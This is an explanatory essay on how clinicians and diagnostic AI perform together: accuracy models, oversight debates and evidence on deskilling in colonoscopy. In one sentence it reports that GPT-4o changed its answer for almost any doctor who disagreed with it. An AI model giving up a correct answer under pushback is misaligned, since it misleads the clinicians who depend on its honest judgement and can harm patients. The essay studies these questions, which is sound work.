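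Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor and an AI each correctly classify 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones, and their errors are independent. At first the doctor always follows her own judgment. After hearing about a lawsuit, she investigates whenever she or the AI suspects disease.

| | Keeps her own answer | Investigates if either suspects disease |
|---|---|---|
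| Sick patients missed | 20 | 4 |
| Healthy patients investigated | 180 | 324 |
| Retention rate r | 1 | 0.1 |
| Adoption rate s | 0 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 67.2% |

She finds 16 more sick patients and investigates 144 more healthy ones. This may be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the test is harmless, and a patient might well prefer it. But she is no better at telling a correct warning from a false one. As with the hip fractures, r and s are now both 1 among the sick and both 0 among the healthy. The overall rates are low only because most patients are healthy.

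Pressure can also push her to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, for example if her hospital asks for a written reason whenever she departs from it. If she always follows it, r falls to 0 and s rises to 1. With an equally good AI, her accuracy stays at 80%. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, her accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, although she has learned nothing and no longer catches any of the AI's mistakes. Some pressure of this kind might have helped the radiologists reading knee scans, who adopted only 16% of the AI's corrections, but it would do harm where the doctor reads scans better than the AI.

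If s rises after a hospital changes its rules, the hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors now judge the AI better. It would need to calculate r and s separately for patients with and without the disease. If doctors are only testing more, both rates rise among the sick and fall among the healthy. If they are only following the AI more, s rises and r falls in both groups. Better judgement would raise the sum of r and s in at least one group without lowering it in the other.

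## What each scenario asks of the clinician and how each fails

A hospital should find out which scenario its doctors are in before it tries to change how they respond to AI. Each scenario requires something different of a clinician, and a remedy that works in one may be useless in another.

| | What the clinician must do | What the AI must supply | How the team fails | Would anyone notice? | Closest case |
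|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Judge every case independently, then settle almost every disagreement correctly | Answers formed without hers, with errors on different patients | Both partners make the same mistake | Rarely, until the patient comes back | Hip fractures, counting only patients who had one |
| Complementary | Know where she is weaker than the AI and where she is stronger | Steady performance, with results for each kind of patient | Her knowledge of these strengths is missing or out of date | Only if the hospital tracks both partners' results | Spinal X-rays, and probably Swedish breast screening |
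| Conflict | Find out who is right before she decides | A finding she can check, early enough to act on it | She overrules the partner who was right | The disagreement is obvious, but the mistake may not be | Knee MRI, and chest X-rays read with CheXpert |

### Ideal: errors that nobody looks for

None of the clinical teams described so far was Ideal for all its patients, and the standard is very strict. If two partners are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, even a doctor who settles nine in ten of their disagreements correctly brings the team only to 92.8%, about three points short of the 96% ceiling.

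A team that reached the ceiling would fail only through false confirmation. Clinicians seldom catch such errors by themselves, according to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), because people monitor very reliable systems poorly and check an output less carefully when it supports what they already suspect.

A hospital can find these errors by rechecking a random sample of cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed. The two partners above agree on 68 patients in every 100 and are wrong about 4 of them, so a sample of 100 agreed cases would contain about six mistakes. If their errors overlap as in the earlier table, they agree on 80 patients and are wrong about 10, so the same sample would contain 12 or 13. The recheck also shows roughly how much the errors overlap, but it needs larger samples as the partners improve. If the AI were right 95% of the time and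 the errors were independent, 100 agreed cases would contain only about one mistake.

### Complementary: knowledge that goes out of date

Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of X-rays correctly, whoever the patient is. Her AI is right for 95% of ordinary patients but only 60% of those with metal implants, and she sees equal numbers of each. She has learned this, so she follows the AI on ordinary patients and relies on her own reading for the others. The table shows, in percentages, what happens if the AI changes but she keeps doing this.

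| | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she formed the habit | 80 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| A new scanner cuts the AI to 70% on ordinary patients | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| An update raises the AI to 90% on patients with implants | 80 | 92.5 | 87.5 |

The new scanner makes the team worse than the radiologist alone, and good follow-up might reveal the extra errors. The team's shortfall after the update is harder to notice because no patient does worse than before, even though the AI alone would now beat the team by five points.

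Real systems do change in this way. GPT-4o changed its answer for almost any doctor who disagreed with it, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning rejected most good corrections, so a doctor who had learned how to handle the first would misjudge the second. A doctor cannot be expected to discover such a change alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, points out that a clinician cannot inspect the training data or spot a gradual change in the patients the system is used on. It recommends that developers validate each update and that hospitals test and monitor the software locally.

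### Conflict: what it takes to settle a case

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an essay in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. She thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

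She needs new evidence, such as an older scan that shows whether the nodule has grown, because looking harder at the same image may not help. She also needs to be free to act on that evidence. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a proposal with four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A clinician can have some of these without the others. The clinical officers in Nairobi always had the authority to change a plan, but in an early version of their software the alerts came after they had explained the plan to the patient, when changing it was awkward.

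A hospital can count disagreements, unlike false confirmations, but learning who was right is harder. If the endocrinologist wrongly accepts the warning, a biopsy will probably show the mistake within weeks, but if she wrongly rejects it, a slow-growing cancer might not show up for years. A hospital that counts only the mistakes it discovers quickly could conclude that its doctors follow the AI too often when they actually follow it too rarely.

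### How common each scenario is

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that humans and AI working together usually perform worse than the better of the two alone. The average shortfall across its 106 experiments was 0.23, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.39. The results varied widely, and very little of that variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor predictor for any one hospital.

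The kind of task explained some of the variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most of the diagnostic studies here, teams did worse than the better partner by an effect size of 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, teams beat the better partner by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can hand to the AI. A doctor may therefore be more likely to achieve synergy when drafting a letter with AI than when reading a scan with it.

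Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference on average. This fits the melanoma and chest X-ray results, though a confidence signal can sometimes help, as it did for the endoscopists who noticed a wavering output. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work into separate tasks beforehand. Their teams beat the better partner by 0.22, with an uncertainty range from 0.42 worse to 0.87 better. Dividing the work this way seems most likely to produce a Complementary team, but it was almost untested in mid-2023.

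### What health-care studies leave out

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found much more positive results. In 121 of the studies (86%), the results favoured clinicians working with AI.

The two reviews are compatible because they make different comparisons. Most of the health-care studies tested augmentation, meaning whether clinicians did better with AI than without it. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 cannot show whether a team was Complementary or in Conflict. Some of the 121 favourable results were about time saved or whether clinicians liked the system, and Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of clinical benefit.

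The table shows how seldom researchers measured some of the other things that matter here.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Trust, by any method | 57 of 140 |
| Trust, by asking clinicians about it | 41 of those 57 |
| Trust, by observing what clinicians did | 17 of those 57 |
| Whether trust matched the AI's accuracy | 6 of those 57 |
| Patients' health, in studies of treatment decisions | 4 of 26 |

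Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI is a weak substitute for watching them use it. The radiologists who distrusted the supposed "CHEST-AI" followed its wrong advice about as often as a colleague's. Strong and colleagues also point out that efficiency measures can miss the extra work that AI creates, such as checking its output, dealing with false alarms and explaining its behaviour to patients. This work can use up the time the software was meant to save.

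Counting r and s would fill some of these gaps. However, *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects to measuring clinicians' use of AI mainly by whether they accept or reject its answers. A clinician may follow part of a recommendation, or use the AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague. Wrong advice can help a patient if it leads the clinician to order a test that finds something else.

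These are good reasons not to judge every medical AI by the three scenarios. A program that summarizes a patient's records may give no answer for the clinician to accept or reject. The reasons are weaker for a yes-or-no reading of a scan, where r and s describe most of what matters. Even then, a hospital should record what happened to the patient afterwards, because a wrong diagnosis that leads to a useful test does less harm than one that sends the patient home.

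### How a better AI changes the scenario

A team can move from Complementary to Conflict just because its AI improves. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, keeps 90% of her own right answers and adopts half of the AI's right answers. Suppose also that her errors and the AI's are independent. The last column shows what share of the AI's right answers she would have to adopt for the team to outperform both the doctor alone and the AI alone. All figures are percentages.

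| AI alone | Team | Scenario | Adoption rate s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76.2 | Complementary | 16 |
| 70 | 78.4 | Complementary | 10 |
| 80 | 80.6 | Complementary | 48 |
| 90 | 82.8 | Conflict | 77 |
| 95 | 83.9 | Conflict | 89 |

The team enters the Conflict scenario when the AI's accuracy passes about 81%. Each improvement in the AI helps the clinician's patients slightly, but every 10 points of AI accuracy add only 2.2 points to the team's accuracy, because she still rejects half of the correct answers she did not reach herself.

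The gap between doctors and AI is already much wider in some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which uses several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that there were 304 such cases and that physicians without references were right on 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

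These results compare the system with physicians working without it, so they give no r or s. If errors were independent and physicians used the system as the doctor above uses hers, every 100 cases would divide roughly like this:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the physician right | 6 | 9 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Neither right | 11 | 11 |
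| Ideal ceiling | 89 | 89 |
| Team with r = 0.9 and s = 0.5 | 62 | 67 |

On the very hard cases, the physician would gain 26 points from using the AI, but the team would still do 21 points worse than the AI alone. Even a physician who never gave up a right answer would have to adopt more than 88% of the AI's right answers to beat the AI.

She could still be valuable for the six patients whom only she diagnoses correctly, but finding them is difficult. When she and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right about nine times in ten, so a general feeling that it has missed something is not enough reason to overrule it. She needs a specific reason, such as a symptom the patient mentioned to her but nobody typed in.

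The comparison puts physicians at a disadvantage because the study tested generalists working alone, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult (Sizov, 2026, in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA). If a specialist were right on 70% of them, the same r and s would bring the specialist working with the AI to about 81%, just below the AI alone. Sizov also reports that much of the system's advantage comes from the underlying language models, so it will probably grow as they improve. Microsoft has begun a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with real patients, whose information will not already be organized into a case.

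### Should clinicians still check the AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this arrangement, often called "clinician in the loop", rests on a "fragile assumption". It requires doctors who are already short of time and attention to catch errors in complex, opaque software while caring for patients. In their view, it moves responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a reliable safeguard.

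Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar case in *The Lancet* in June, arguing that time pressure and automation bias often reduce the review to "cursory approvals", according to HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (2026).

A more radical argument appeared in *JAMA* in August. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect that when an AI is better than doctors, having doctors review its work will make the results worse, even if the doctors are diligent. They cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which human-AI teams did no better than medical AI alone. They also compare medicine with chess, where teams of people and computers were once stronger than computers alone but had lost that advantage by 2017. They predict that AI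 could work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

The two criticisms have different remedies. If doctors miss the AI's errors because they have no time, a hospital could give them fewer cases and more time for each. If they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, more time could lead them to reject more good answers. The results in earlier sections give some support to Emanuel's side. The AI performed better than the clinicians in four of the seven clinical studies, and in all four, clinicians who overrode it were wrong more often than right.

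One reason to keep the review is that most of the evidence for AI alone comes from simulated examinations, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a *BMJ* journal, likens these tests to licensing exams, which assess complex reasoning in isolation but do not cover the breadth of clinical work. A few recent studies still found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. Two of the *JAMA* authors also have financial interests in AI. One runs the health AI company Curai Health, and the other has investments in it and in OpenAI.

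Patients want the review too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. Their preference is a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't show that the doctor catches mistakes.

A hospital can let doctors override the AI freely in some kinds of cases and restrict overrides in others. To decide which, it can record each override and later check who was right. Doctors should keep making the kinds of overrides that are usually right, for example those based on the patient's history. For kinds that are usually wrong, the hospital could require a second reader before an override takes effect. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly let people change any answer for any reason, so their poor average result does not show that a narrower right to override would fail.

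### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A doctor can correct the AI only if she can still do the task without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

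*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced such software. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the endoscopists no longer found adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

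The patients in the two periods may not have been comparable. Nobody randomly assigned them, and the season or the mix of patients could have changed. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" (printed with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They add that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, randomized trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

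A later Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm.

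| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. That comparison allowed for differences between endoscopists but not between patients, and the inexperienced group's patients were older and more often had symptoms in the last phase. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower falls outside that range, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

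Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. This would be only partly reassuring, because clinicians are in the same position as the Polish endoscopists for as long as their hospital keeps using AI.

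Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may have paid the software little attention and had little to unlearn, since they found no more growths with it than without it. The result for the inexperienced group is also uncertain, because they had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

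In a three-year Japanese study, endoscopists who were already good at finding growths kept their improved results when they worked without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the study team sees no evidence of lost skill but advises caution. Pedersen and colleagues add that ordinary learning over the three years could explain the result.

Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which is a mistake about one patient, from loss of skill, which builds up as doctors practise a task less. They prefer to call the loss of skill "skill reallocation", because an endoscopist who spends less effort searching for growths may spend more on inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to remove. In their view, reallocation becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them.

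Some skills become unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, surgeons learned to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison is encouraging, but it applies to AI only if the software, or something else, can catch the errors that doctors no longer can.

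A doctor's loss of skill can also push a team into Conflict, and a hospital that measures only the team's accuracy would see just part of that loss. Take the doctor and AI who are each right 80% of the time, with r at 0.9 and s at 0.5, and whose team is right 86.4% of the time. If the doctor's own accuracy falls by 10 points to 70% and nothing else changes, the team's falls by less than 6 points to 80.6%, barely above the AI's. If the doctor's accuracy falls to 65%, the team's drops to 77.7%, and the team would do better to follow the AI every time.

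For this reason, van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. They also recommend regular practice with the software switched off, in simulation or in routine work. No trial has shown how much of this practice a doctor needs. If it involves real patients, some will go without AI help that might have found a growth.
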